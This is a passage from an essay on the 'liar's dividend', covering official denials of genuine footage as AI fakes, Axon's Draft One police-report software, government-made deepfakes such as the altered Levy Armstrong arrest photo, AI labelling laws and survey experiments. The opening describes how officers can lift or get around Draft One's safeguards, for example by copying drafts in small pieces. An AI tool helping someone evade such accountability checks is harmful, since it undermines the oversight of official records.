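The other safeguards vary in strength. By default, Axon blocks the tool for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest, but a department can lift both blocks. It can also have the software insert absurd errors, such as a spy ring of trained squirrels, which officers must delete before they can submit the report. Another setting requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, but moving words counts as a change. An officer who copies the text in small pieces can take up to half of a draft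 before having to sign for it.

A kept first draft settles most disputes over authorship, because anyone can compare it with the final report and see what the officer changed. The exception is when the officer typed or dictated extra details beforehand, which the software works into the draft. Axon logs that an officer added such notes but does not store them. If the draft says "the suspect reached for his waistband" and nobody says anything like it on the recording, the officer may have added it or the software may have invented it. California defines the first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence" and does not require agencies to keep the notes, so an officer could still blame the software for that sentence.

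The excuse may not help an officer much in court, because the officer has signed a statement that the facts are true, and Axon's default wording adds a willingness to testify to them. The signature makes the officer responsible for an error, but it does not show whether the officer lied or failed to read carefully. The officer benefits from that uncertainty in departmental discipline, because police departments generally punish lying much more severely than carelessness.

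### Doubt as a reason to record more

If people can no longer trust a single clip, one response is to record everything. Chesney and Citron predicted in *Deep Fakes* that companies would sell "immutable life logs", continuous and tamper-proof records of a customer's movements, words and actions. A politician falsely shown in a hotel room by a fake video could then produce a certified alibi. They did not recommend these services and expected few individuals to want them. But they thought employers might require staff to use them, much as police forces had adopted dashboard and body cameras, partly because the records would also reveal misconduct.

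Chesney and Citron also described how keeping a log could stop being voluntary. Once many people keep logs, those who don't start to look as if they have something to hide, which the law professor Scott Peppet had called the "unraveling" of privacy. Even someone who refuses will appear in other people's logs. The state need not build this archive itself, because police could go to the company that holds it. They thought US investigators would probably need a warrant, following a 2018 Supreme Court decision on phone location records. But a lawful search could still turn up unrelated offences, or embarrassing facts that give an investigator leverage.

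This would worsen the imbalance that the civil-liberties argument starts from. A private person would hand over a complete record to rebut a possible fake, while an official accused of wrongdoing could still decide which agency footage to release. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, cited by Pfefferkorn, has also warned that doubt about media creates incentives for more surveillance.

As a forecast, the argument has only modest support so far. Police body cameras spread in the United States before convincing fakes were common, largely in response to disputes over police violence, so doubt about AI cannot explain their growth. No mass market for certified alibis has appeared. The clearest example of doubt leading to more record-keeping is the California law, which lawmakers passed because nobody could tell who had written a report. The extra records are about officers as well as the public, which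 is a better result than Chesney and Citron feared. But the drafts also describe suspects, victims and witnesses, and Axon's system indefinitely stores any draft that is not linked to an evidence file.

Draft One also gives police a direct reason to record more. Axon advises officers to turn on their cameras on the way to a call, describe aloud what they observe and repeat what people tell them, because a fuller transcript makes a fuller report. The official account then draws on the officer's own commentary. If an officer said "stop resisting" to someone lying still, those words would enter the transcript, and the software could not check them against the video, which it does not use.

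### The police case

The Epstein case is also an argument for more state recording. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation and Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Custody* (2023) lists keeping security cameras working among the prison system's long-standing problems. The jail's recorder had failed, so investigators lacked most of the footage that could have given a fuller view. Epstein's brother Mark, who believes Epstein was murdered, told CBS News that without a recording from inside the tier nobody can tell whether the cell door was properly locked. A working camera there could have shown whether it was. Body cameras can likewise clear a falsely accused officer, and complete official footage is one of the best ways to rebut a fake video of an arrest.

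Police also have sound reasons not to publish everything. Officers film inside homes, and their footage shows victims, children and bystanders. As AI tools make it easier to identify a face or clone a voice, publishing such footage exposes these people to more harm. But the agency invoking privacy is often the one the footage might embarrass. Redaction can meet many of these concerns, and the House Oversight Committee released its documents on the understanding that the department would remove victims' identities. The department still decides what to black out, however, so some reformers want an outside body to hold a copy or rule on release.

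An ongoing investigation is a stronger reason to delay releasing footage, though only until the case closes. Detectives don't want a suspect or witness to see the footage first and fit a story to it. The same concern applies to police officers who use Draft One. The software drafts the report from the recording and shows the officer the transcript during editing, but the officer signs the report as an accurate account of their own recollection. If the report later matches the footage, a court learns much less from that than it would if the officer had written from memory first.

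## The view that official denial is old and gains little from AI

Officials can deny genuine footage without mentioning AI. Sceptics about the liar's dividend think officials who blame AI are giving a new reason for denials they would have made anyway. They can point to many denials of genuine footage from before generative AI.

### Two denials from 2017

On 1 October 2017 Catalonia held an independence referendum that Spain's government, backed by its constitutional court, considered illegal. Police tried to stop the vote, and pictures of officers hitting voters spread around the world. Oppenheim's *Catalan referendum* (2017) reported that by the next day the foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, was talking of "fake photos". Three weeks later he told the BBC that many of the pictures "have been proven to be fake pictures". When the interviewer pressed him, he said that some were fake and that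 any force had been "provoked", according to El Nacional's *Spanish minister tells BBC that many police brutality images were fake news* (2017).

Some of the images were misleading. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates disinformation, found in *#ElectionWatch* (2017) that a number of them came from earlier clashes and that at least one had been doctored. But Human Rights Watch concluded that police had used batons on protesters who posed no threat, as DW reported. The Catalan government, which was a party to the dispute, counted 1,066 people who sought medical care, according to Catalan News' *Police violence in Catalonia is 'fake news', says Spanish minister* (2017). Dastis needed only a few misleading pictures, such as old photographs with false captions, to cast doubt on many genuine ones. Supporters of the Iranian government later did much the same with the AI-generated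 morgue picture.

Over the winter of 2016–17, news outlets published secret recordings of a man insulting disabled people, Black people and women. People said the voice belonged to Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan. Fouts called the recordings "phony, engineered tapes" and refused to resign. In March he suggested that Adobe could have had a part in them, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Warren Mayor Jim Fouts still denies it's his voice* (2017). Adobe had demonstrated an experimental voice-editing program a few months earlier, so new software made even this early denial somewhat more plausible. Several experts identified the voice as his, and one of the people who had recorded him gave reporters the complete recording for testing, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Fouts tape is not phony, experts say*.

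In November 2019 Fouts won a fourth term with 57% of the vote, still insisting that political enemies had manufactured the tapes, according to Michigan Public's *Fouts wins fourth term as Warren mayor* (2019). Some voters may have thought the tapes were real and voted for him anyway, for unrelated reasons, so his victory doesn't show that voters believed him. Sceptics can cite either explanation, because he didn't need a convincing AI excuse in either case. Officials have also always been able to issue a plain denial, and survey experiments have found only that a claim of fakery works at least as well as a plain denial.

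### Denials that nobody has to believe

Governments have also gained from denials that hardly anyone believed. Covert action means secret operations by which one state tries to change events in another. A 1948 US directive required planners of these operations to ensure that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if someone uncovered them. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that this standard was largely a myth, especially for secret wars. For example, American newspapers discussed the training of Cuban exiles before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961.

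They separate whether people can see who is behind an operation from whether the government admits it, which the American definition treats as one question. Many operations were visible but unacknowledged, a condition they call "implausible deniability". British officials had already drawn a similar distinction in 1964, between "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's role, and "deniable" ones, which might leave fairly good evidence of it but which ministers judged they could still deny in Parliament or at the United Nations.

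Cormac and Aldrich describe several ways in which a government can gain from a denial that fails to convince:

- It can send a threat. Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor could deter Iran only if Iran saw through Israel's denials.
- It can avoid a wider war, because a rival is under less pressure to retaliate for something that nobody has officially admitted. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria, and silence about their role helped to calm the crisis.
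- It can gain time. There was ample evidence of Russian forces in Ukraine in 2014, but Western news organisations still reported Moscow's flat denials respectfully, and by the time other states can investigate such an operation the damage is done.

They also mention that President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82% after the Bay of Pigs. This example fits less well, because Kennedy had publicly accepted responsibility by then. It shows that a leader can survive or even benefit from exposure, but not that denial helps.

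Deniability can also protect a leader from blame for what subordinates did, because the leader can claim not to have known and punish a supposed rogue. Cormac and Aldrich note that some scholars see this as its main purpose. Calling a recording AI-made doesn't help here, because a minister who blames a rogue officer for a beating accepts that the beating happened.

If unbelieved denials can succeed, a more believable excuse may not add much. But the theory concerns relations between states. Rival governments often have their own reasons to go along with a pretence, but the family of someone killed by the police does not. The Ukrainian example also supports the opposing view. Moscow gained time partly because journalists felt obliged to report its denial alongside the evidence, and any official can say "that video is AI" in seconds, though the claim takes longer to check. Cormac and Aldrich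 show that officials can benefit from denial without AI, but not that AI doesn't help them.

### Photographs were never self-proving

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argues that fears of a collapse of trust in images are much older than deepfakes. The paper quotes the *New York World*, which asked in 1869, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" William Mumler, a New York photographer, had just stood trial for fraud because he sold portraits in which ghosts appeared beside the sitter. Habgood-Coote also describes Eugène Appert, who made montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune of 1871 and sold them as genuine photographs. Appert posed actors and replaced their heads with those of real Communards. In 1898 film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War.

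Habgood-Coote is mainly answering the philosopher Regina Rini. In her account, people learn from a video much as they learn from seeing, without having to trust whoever made it. Video can therefore act as a check on what people say. Once deepfakes exist, viewers must trust a video's maker as they would trust a speaker, so video can no longer serve as an independent check.

Habgood-Coote replies that viewers have always depended on other people. A thermometer is reliable because people design, make and maintain it properly, and a news photograph is reliable because photographers and editors follow rules and punish those who break them. American journalists once used "fake" as a neutral word for embellishing a story. By the late 1890s it had become an insult in the profession, and newspaper photographers later used it against colleagues who manipulated pictures. On this view, deepfakes make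 an already imperfect practice somewhat less reliable, and better rules can repair some of the damage.

The disagreement is partly about how much a change of degree matters. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, also thinks the change is one of degree, since recordings now carry less information than they did, but considers it a serious threat to knowledge. A video of a beating would be close to proof if almost nobody could fake one, but viewers could learn very little from it if fakes became nearly as common as real videos. A large enough change of degree can therefore cause most of the harm that Rini fears.

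Part of Habgood-Coote's case is out of date. He argued that convincing deepfakes were hard to make, requiring large sets of images and skilled impersonators, and cited clumsy 2022 fakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin. But viewers in the 2026 tests described earlier could not tell the best generated clips from real ones. His argument about rules does not depend on the quality of fakes. It is stronger for newspapers than for strangers' phone videos, because a press photographer can lose a career for faking a picture, while an anonymous account usually loses nothing.

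### What courts can already do

*"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom* (Pfefferkorn, 2020) also uses the Mumler trial as an early example. Professional photographers testified that pictures were easy to manipulate, and pointed out that the sitter's shadow and the ghost's fell in different directions. For Pfefferkorn, the case shows how long American courts have dealt with faked images. The courts require whoever offers a recording to show that it is what they say it is, and they let the other side cross-examine witnesses and call experts.

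Pfefferkorn also describes a British custody dispute in which a mother submitted an audio file that sounded like the father threatening her. His lawyers obtained the original file, studied its metadata and exposed the forgery. She concludes that the existing rules are adequate and that a stricter test for video would do more harm than good by keeping out genuine evidence.

However, Mumler won his case, as Pfefferkorn acknowledges in a footnote, even though the experts explained how he could have made the ghosts. At a meeting of their association in 1875, a member remarked that calling something a fraud was easy and proving it was "quite another matter". The custody case turned out better because the father's lawyers could get the original file, which people challenging an official recording often cannot get.

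Pfefferkorn also conceded that disputes over possible deepfakes were likely to make cases longer and more expensive, partly because the few experts able to examine the files could charge a premium. She foresaw a "reverse CSI effect", named after the television crime series, in which jurors who know that authentication software exists give little weight to a video unless somebody has used the software to check it. Defence lawyers would be tempted to encourage such doubts, because the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

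Still, the outcomes so far mostly support her. For example, attempts to dismiss incriminating videos as deepfakes failed in three US states. The Fouts case shows why courts may handle such denials better than politics does. He had repeatedly told the public the tapes were fake, but under oath in August 2019 he refused to say whether they were authentic, according to Detroit Metro Times. A false answer could have led to a perjury charge. Most official denials carry no such risk, because officials make them to reporters or on social media.

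### Minneapolis, January 2026

Two killings in Minneapolis are a good test of the sceptics' view, because by then anyone could have claimed that the footage was AI-generated. Federal immigration agents shot Renee Good in her car on 7 January and Alex Pretti on 24 January. The Department of Homeland Security said that Good had tried to run over an agent, and that Pretti had approached officers with a handgun and resisted when they tried to disarm him.

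Bystanders had filmed both shootings. Their videos of Pretti showed him holding a phone, and an agent appeared to take his gun away before the first shots. The footage of Good was more open to dispute. Her front wheels seemed to be turning away from the agent as he fired, but the car was moving and he was close to it, and officials continued to call the shooting self-defence. In both cases officials made claims about what the dead person had done, and those claims did not depend on calling any recording fake.

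WITNESS said the footage directly contradicted official statements and forced political and institutional responses. Its director, Sam Gregory, told *The New York Times* that the case was "clearly an affirmation that we can still show what's real with video". WITNESS promotes video as evidence, so its approval is unsurprising, but Gregory's judgement is more persuasive because he has warned for years that officials could exploit doubt about deepfakes.

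An altered image of Pretti's death, made by using AI to make real footage look clearer and more dramatic, spread widely online. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, displayed it on the Senate floor, and his office later said it regretted the mistake. WITNESS says the image became a tool for discrediting the authentic evidence, and Gregory warned that "you just need to cast doubt". The altered image gave people who disliked the genuine videos something false to point to, but it does not seem to have rescued the official account, since anyone could compare the image with several genuine recordings.

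Officials gave a disputed account of a killing, as officials did long before AI, and ordinary video exposed its weaknesses, which supports the sceptics' main point. But the circumstances made this unusually easy, because several people were filming in daylight in an American city, they could publish within minutes, and the national press was already there.

### Cheaper fakes and the lone witness

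Those who take the liar's dividend more seriously reply that fakes have become much cheaper and faster to make since the older cases. Pfefferkorn's article cites a journalist who needed two weeks and $552 to make a deepfake in 2019. By 2026 LTX 2.3, the open video model described earlier, needed about three minutes to make a short clip. This makes a denial more believable, because an official no longer has to suggest that a skilled enemy spent weeks on a forgery. Officials can also find real fakes to point to more easily. Dastis had to rely largely on old, reused pictures, whereas a victim's supporters may now make an AI version of the event within hours, as somebody did after Pretti's death.

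Many people also film alone. Several former employees had recorded Fouts, and bystanders in Minneapolis filmed from more than one position, but someone who films a beating alone at night has a single clip and perhaps a reason to stay anonymous. The people in Shiraz who photographed blood on a pavement were in this position.

Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, makes a related reply about courts. Dashti agrees with Pfefferkorn that existing tools are useful and that panic is unwarranted, but argues that synthetic doubt strains those tools because a party can raise it against almost any recording. The objection can be worth making even if it doesn't persuade the judges, because it can delay a case or force an expensive argument between experts, which a government can afford more easily than a witness or a local journalist. The cost can also hurt defendants,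 who may lack the expert or original file needed to test the state's evidence.

Sceptics can answer that lone witnesses were at a disadvantage long before AI, because without a phone they had only their word against an officer's. Even a disputed clip gives investigators a place, a time and perhaps a face to check, so a witness whose video is doubted is still better off than a witness in 1990 who had no video. But that person is worse off than a witness in 2015, whose video most viewers would have accepted without question.

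## The view that governments may make synthetic media, and the limits proposed

Governments make some of the fakes that give people reason to doubt a lone witness's clip. Some officials openly defend this, and some scholars think a democracy could occasionally be right to do it. Their arguments are much stronger for some uses than for others.

### The case for official fakes

NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that its account posts memes "to effectively communicate our message". Much of this material is as obviously fictional as a newspaper cartoon. In January 2026, for example, President Trump posted an AI-generated picture of himself holding an American flag in Greenland, next to his vice president and secretary of state. Few people who followed the news would have thought it showed a real visit. If an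 official may commission a cartoon, it is hard to see why using AI to draw it should be wrong.

Armies have long used decoys and false messages, and the laws of war allow such ruses, though they forbid feigning surrender in order to kill. *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (2024), by Daniel Byman, Daniel Linna and V. S. Subrahmanian, gives examples of what AI could add. A fake order might stop soldiers from invading a defenceless country. Before an invasion, a democracy might plant a video, meant only for Vladimir Putin, in which a Russian general sounds disloyal. If such a video prevented a war, it would save many lives by deceiving the aggressor.

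Police officers have long posed online as drug buyers or as children. With a synthetic face, they don't have to use a real child's photograph, and software that can keep up a conversation lets one officer run many conversations at once. If the operation ends in a prosecution, the defence can challenge it and a judge can rule on entrapment. But when police use an invented person only to gather intelligence, there may never be a trial, and the people they deceived may never find out.

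### Seven questions for a democracy

Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, in *Government Use of Deepfakes*, a 2024 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, advise democracies against deepfakes in general. They think discovery would damage a government's credibility, but allow that rare cases deserve serious thought. An official considering a deepfake should ask:

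- whether it is likely to work
- who will see it
- what harm it could do
- whether it is legal
- who the target is
- what the goal is
- whether anyone could trace it back to the government.

Their shorter article, quoted above, explains how the answers to several of these questions would count against a plan. Fake orders from one general might help in a narrow situation but would probably have little strategic effect. A video that only a few enemy intelligence officers see does less damage than one that spreads online and misleads the government's own citizens. The enemy might also respond by invading sooner or by purging the officers it now suspects.

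Byman and colleagues expect the public to find out in most cases. Fact-checkers may spot the fake, an agency proud of its work may leak it, or better software may expose it years later. They wrote in 2024 that detectors were improving rapidly. Detectors did badly on new video generators in the 2026 tests described earlier, which makes exposure by software less likely, but leaks remain a serious risk.

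Once an American deepfake is exposed, the target can dismiss any damaging footage as an American fake, even if it is real. Venezuela's communications minister disputed the genuine boat-strike video without any such exposure, and a proven American deepfake would have made his claim more believable. Much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision to use a deepfake, such as protesters in an authoritarian country trying to get real footage believed.

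Byman and colleagues (2024) want a working group to weigh all this, run by the White House, with members from the defence, justice, state and treasury departments and the office that oversees US intelligence. *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) called for a government-wide review. The 2024 group may also include someone from outside government with a security clearance, because national security officials tend to overlook effects at home. If the United States faked evidence that a foreign dictator was persecuting a minority, members of that minority living in America would fear for their relatives and might lobby Congress in response.

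The outside member is a good idea but a weak check, because everyone else in the group would answer to the president whose policy the deepfake served. The article also does not give Congress or the courts any part in the decision. The scheme deals with foreign policy, so it would not apply if the White House published a doctored photograph of an American citizen.

### The arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

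On 18 January 2026 demonstrators interrupted a Sunday service at Cities Church in St Paul, Minnesota, because one of its pastors was a senior official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Four days later federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead the protest. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) describes the video that her husband shot. When an agent held up a phone and appeared to film her, she asked why. The agent replied, "It's not going to be on Twitter," and then, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

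That morning the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest on X. Levy Armstrong's expression in it is neutral. About 30 minutes later the White House account posted the same photograph, altered to show her sobbing. The caption called her a "far-left agitator" and said that she had been arrested for "orchestrating church riots". EFF pointed out that the altered version also darkened her skin. It carried no label or visible watermark, and Vice President JD Vance reposted it, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

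Within hours, the White House confirmed to CNN that it had posted an altered image, Martucci reported in *Experts*, a Minnesota Reformer article. Kaelan Dorr, the White House deputy communications director, wrote on X: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." He accused critics of defending "perpetrators of heinous crimes". Levy Armstrong had been under arrest for less than a day, and no court had convicted her.

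Software was much less help than Noem's post in showing what had happened. Google's AI image tools hide a watermark called SynthID in their pictures, and Google offers a checker that looks for it. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* reports that the checker first indicated that Google's AI tools had altered the picture. The Intercept tested the picture again at Google's request and got inconsistent results, including a finding that the crying image was authentic. A Google spokesperson said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy, and The Intercept revised its article and headline.

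So the watermark check did not establish which tool somebody had used. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who had examined the White House window video, told CBS News that AI was probably used but that he could not tell how the editing was done. The alteration itself was not in doubt, because anyone could compare the two official versions.

If Noem had not posted the unaltered photograph first, her department would have held the only copy, and the checker's "authentic" result would have been useful to the White House. The husband's video runs for more than seven minutes and shows no crying, but it ends with the arrest, so officials could have said that the tears came later.

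### What the image did to the case

Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, said that the White House was prejudicing the potential jury pool. Prosecutors are supposed to avoid public comments likely to turn people against a defendant. Pete Johnson, a Minneapolis defence lawyer and former prosecutor, told Martucci that defence lawyers can use such comments to challenge the charges before trial. But the White House press office is not the prosecution, and it is unclear whether a judge would hold prosecutors responsible for its jokes.

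The Intercept asked two other defence lawyers, who disagreed about how much the picture mattered. Jeffrey Lichtman thought that some people might mistake her apparent weakness and fear for guilt. He would have used the image as evidence of a political prosecution, arguing that the White House controls the attorney general responsible for the arrest. Ron Kuby would have tried to stop officials from doing it again, but expected no dismissal and no meaningful penalty. He thought the real scandal was that the government had turned a disorderly conduct case into a federal one.

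Her lawyers cited the altered photograph as a sign of the government's bad faith in a motion to lift the conditions of her release, which were stricter than those of some co-defendants, according to Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*. By November 2026 the case had grown to 38 defendants, all of whom had pleaded not guilty. MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026) reported that the court was hearing more than five dozen motions, including one alleging selective or vindictive prosecution. The harm that Kushner feared depends on the jurors, and until they are chosen, the picture is more useful to the defence than to the government.

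### How a joke gives deniability

Officials had already conceded that the image was edited. By calling it a meme, they disowned the claim that Levy Armstrong had cried. A joke isn't an assertion, so nobody can prove that the person who told it lied, and anyone who objects can be mocked for missing the point.

This defence works for the Greenland picture but not for the arrest photograph. To find the altered version funny, a viewer has to know that she did not cry. People who saw only the White House post saw what looked like a news photograph, with a caption announcing a real arrest. The Associated Press report that Fortune carried quoted Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's posts. He said people who spend their lives online recognise such a picture instantly, but "your grandparents" may not, because it looks real. He considered a fierce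 reaction an advantage because it helps a post spread. Officials can therefore benefit when some viewers believe the picture, while telling everyone else that it was a joke.

Democrats have also shared misleading images. Senator Dick Durbin's office expressed regret over the altered picture of Alex Pretti's death, while the White House treated its own picture as deliberate and promised more.

Officials who make synthetic media also lose credibility. When NOTUS asked about the White House's use of AI, the spokesperson had to add that photographs of ICE detainees, which Trump had shown to reporters that week, "were not digitally altered". That may well be true, but the public had to take the word of an office that had just posted a fake arrest photograph without a label. Byman and colleagues had warned about this loss of credibility in the context of foreign policy.

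### Invented people

Some fakes work only if the target never learns who made them, so officials cannot admit to them, even as a joke. The usual tool is a persona, an invented person with a name, face and history, whom an agency or its contractor operates online. AI can generate many pictures of the same face, a voice, and fluent conversation in most languages, so a small unit can run far more personas than before. Byman and colleagues note that US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's special forces, was reportedly considering deepfakes for its information operations. Companies have also begun selling AI personas to police.

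Surveillance makes these personas more convincing. An agency that monitors someone's posts, contacts and movements can invent a stranger who grew up in the same town, holds the same grievance and seems to know the same people. The target has nothing to compare the stranger with, whereas viewers had Noem's photograph. If the operation is exposed, the agency's leaders can disown it by blaming a contractor or an overzealous volunteer.

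*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, an article in The Record, describes two campaigns that hid their sponsors behind fronts. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had disrupted both. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who did not know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention.

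If OpenAI's account of its own customers is right, much of the effect of both campaigns came from conventional methods. A real office with real employees, or a byline in a real publication, is better cover than a convincing image. AI seems mainly to have made the documents and articles cheaper to produce. Even so, some of the Russian claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. Those denials were presumably truthful, but the next official who faces a genuine leak can cite them as a precedent for calling it a forgery.

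### Labels in American and European law

The U.S. bill aimed most directly at official images is the *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025), or REAL Act, H.R. 6571. Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, and Pete Sessions, a Republican from Texas, introduced it six weeks before the White House posted the Armstrong image. In *Foster, Sessions Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring Government Agencies to Label Content* (2025), Foster said that Americans should be able to trust information from official sources, and Sessions stressed that agencies could still use AI internally.

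The bill would bar federal officials, expressly including the president and vice president, from publishing content created or manipulated by generative AI unless it carried a prominent disclaimer in plain language. The disclaimer would have to explain briefly how the content was generated or altered and with what technology. Routine text reviewed by staff and minor adjustments such as cropping or changes to brightness would be exempt. Posts on a personal account would be exempt only if they were unrelated to official duties, so a president could not avoid the rule by announcing an arrest on a private account.

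The bill's enforcement provisions are weaker. After a violation, the president, the vice president or the head of the agency concerned would have to retract the content as far as possible and, where appropriate, send a corrected version to the same audience. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, could find a violation even if the White House disagreed. But the penalties are corrective plans and workplace discipline, which would have little effect on a president. The bill also gives the person depicted no right to sue.

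It is also unlikely to become law soon. As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced, and it will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The only enacted law on the tracker, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, deals with sexual images published without consent.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act already requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, including a public authority, must disclose that it is artificial, unless the use is personal and non-professional. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, as Constantin reported shortly beforehand in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026). Generators already on the market had until 2 December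 2026 to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A July amendment created this grace period and delayed other parts of the Act, so older summaries often give the wrong dates. The grace period has now expired, and both duties apply in full.

Under the Act, police need not disclose a deepfake if the law authorises them to use it to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes a similar exception, which applies only with safeguards, for systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric traits. The deepfake exception has no such condition, so any safeguards have to come from the national law that authorises the police or from other European rules. The Act also does not cover systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security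 purposes. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

### Would a label have been enough?

If the REAL Act had been in force in January 2026 and had applied to the Armstrong image, the White House would have had to say beside it that AI had changed her expression and added tears. That disclosure is more useful than a "made with AI" label, which officials could also attach to a picture with only sharper colours. It would have removed most of the deception, and probably the reason for posting the image.

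But the bill covers only generative AI. The White House admitted that the image was altered, but not that AI was used, and Google's checker gave conflicting results. A skilled designer could add the same tears in an ordinary photo editor, and the bill would not require a disclaimer. Levy Armstrong's supporters objected to a false picture of a real arrest, whatever software produced it, so a duty to disclose any material change to an official photograph would address their objection better.

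Officials would find it harder to avoid European law by claiming that an image was a joke. Article 50 lets the maker of an evidently satirical work disclose the fakery in a less intrusive way, but still requires disclosure. And a realistic arrest photograph with an official caption is not evidently satirical. Officials couldn't easily rely on the law enforcement exception either, because mocking somebody after an arrest doesn't help to investigate or prosecute the crime.

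Even a perfect label would not prevent all of the harm. A government that publishes a labelled picture of a defendant in tears still humiliates someone who has not been tried, and does so through its own channels. A juror may also remember the picture and forget the label. Cropping or screenshotting an image can remove its label. Once people are used to seeing labels, they will reasonably assume that an unlabelled official photograph is real, and will be more easily fooled when an official leaves the label off. Another approach would be to sign genuine official recordings so that people can verify them.

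Labels cannot limit the use of a persona or a planted video, because an honest label would end the operation. The REAL Act therefore exempts communications not intended for public release and content made for classified purposes, and the European exceptions cover much of the same material. Useful limits on these uses concern who may approve the deception and who keeps a record of it. Byman and colleagues' working group would handle approval, though inside the executive branch. The REAL Act would leave record-keeping to the agency that makes a classified fake, requiring it to keep a description to accompany the content if it is ever published in unclassified form.

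## Do false claims of AI fakery work on the public?

Limits on official fakes matter partly because every exposed fake makes the next denial of a genuine recording easier to believe. It is hard to tell from real cases how many people believe such denials. Jim Fouts won re-election after calling genuine tapes phony, but nobody knows how he would have done if he had said nothing. Since 2021 researchers have therefore run experiments in which they show people a real embarrassing incident along with a randomly assigned response that the researchers wrote for the politician. Any difference between groups that is too large to be chance must come from the response.

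### Scandals in print and on film

The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran the largest set of tests, five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The four, two Democrats and two Republicans, had all left politics. Some participants saw no response from the politician, and others read a statement calling the story or the video fake. In one version, which drew on the Spanish minister Alfonso Dastis's remarks about Catalonia, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed opponents, as Fouts had.

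Both versions worked against written reports. Participants said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Across the experiments, support rose by 0.17 standard deviations after the statement about uncertainty and by 0.21 after the one blaming opponents. A gain of 0.2 would move a typical participant from the middle of the group that saw no response to about its 58th percentile. According to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, 44% of the people who had only read about the scandal in one experiment said they would not support the politician, and a claim of misinformation cut this to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less opposed to the politician.

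Two of the experiments also showed some participants the incident on video. Calling the video a deepfake produced no clear gain in support in three of the four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, the statement blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, though it had no measurable effect in February 2021. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. The later experiment also came just after the midterm elections, which may have sharpened party loyalty, and drew its sample from a different survey company. The American team could not say which of these changes mattered.

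The gap between print and video may be partly due to wording. To disown an article, the politician only had to say it was untrue, but disowning a video meant claiming that somebody had gone to the trouble of fabricating it, which is harder to believe.

A German experiment from early 2024 found a large effect with video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that the American result came partly from the choice of clips, because participants were already somewhat familiar with some of them and familiar material tends to seem truer. They showed 182 people in Germany a clip of an American state politician, either a Republican from Texas or a Democrat from Connecticut, with slurred speech. They asked participants to imagine seeing the clip on social media with an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read an invented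 statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians averaged about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology.

That is a gap of about one standard deviation, but it doesn't show that the politician gained that much by lying. A politician who apologises for such a clip has confessed to being drunk at work, so the gap also includes anything lost by confessing. A politician who said nothing might also have scored 4.2. The American video tests used silence as the comparison, so both results can be right.

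The American team did test an apology in one experiment with written reports, and a claim of misinformation beat it by only 0.10 standard deviations. The kind of offence may explain much of the difference between the studies, since drunkenness at work bears directly on whether somebody can lead, while people may forgive an old remark. The samples also differed. Nearly two-thirds of the German participants were students, and few would have had any opinion of the politicians beforehand.

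### Whether AI adds anything to a plain denial

The American experiment with the apology is the closest test of the sceptics' view, because it included a politician who simply denied the story. Claiming misinformation raised support by 0.06 standard deviations more than the denial did, a difference that could be due to chance.

This supports the sceptics less than it seems to. The experiment had 2,996 participants in three groups, so about 1,000 people heard each response. A standard calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range for the true extra gain of slightly below zero to nearly 0.15, and the top of that range would be most of the claims' gain over silence. The American team also suggested that plain denials may work better than they used to, because people now suspect everything. If so, a tie between the two responses wouldn't mean that fakes had changed nothing.

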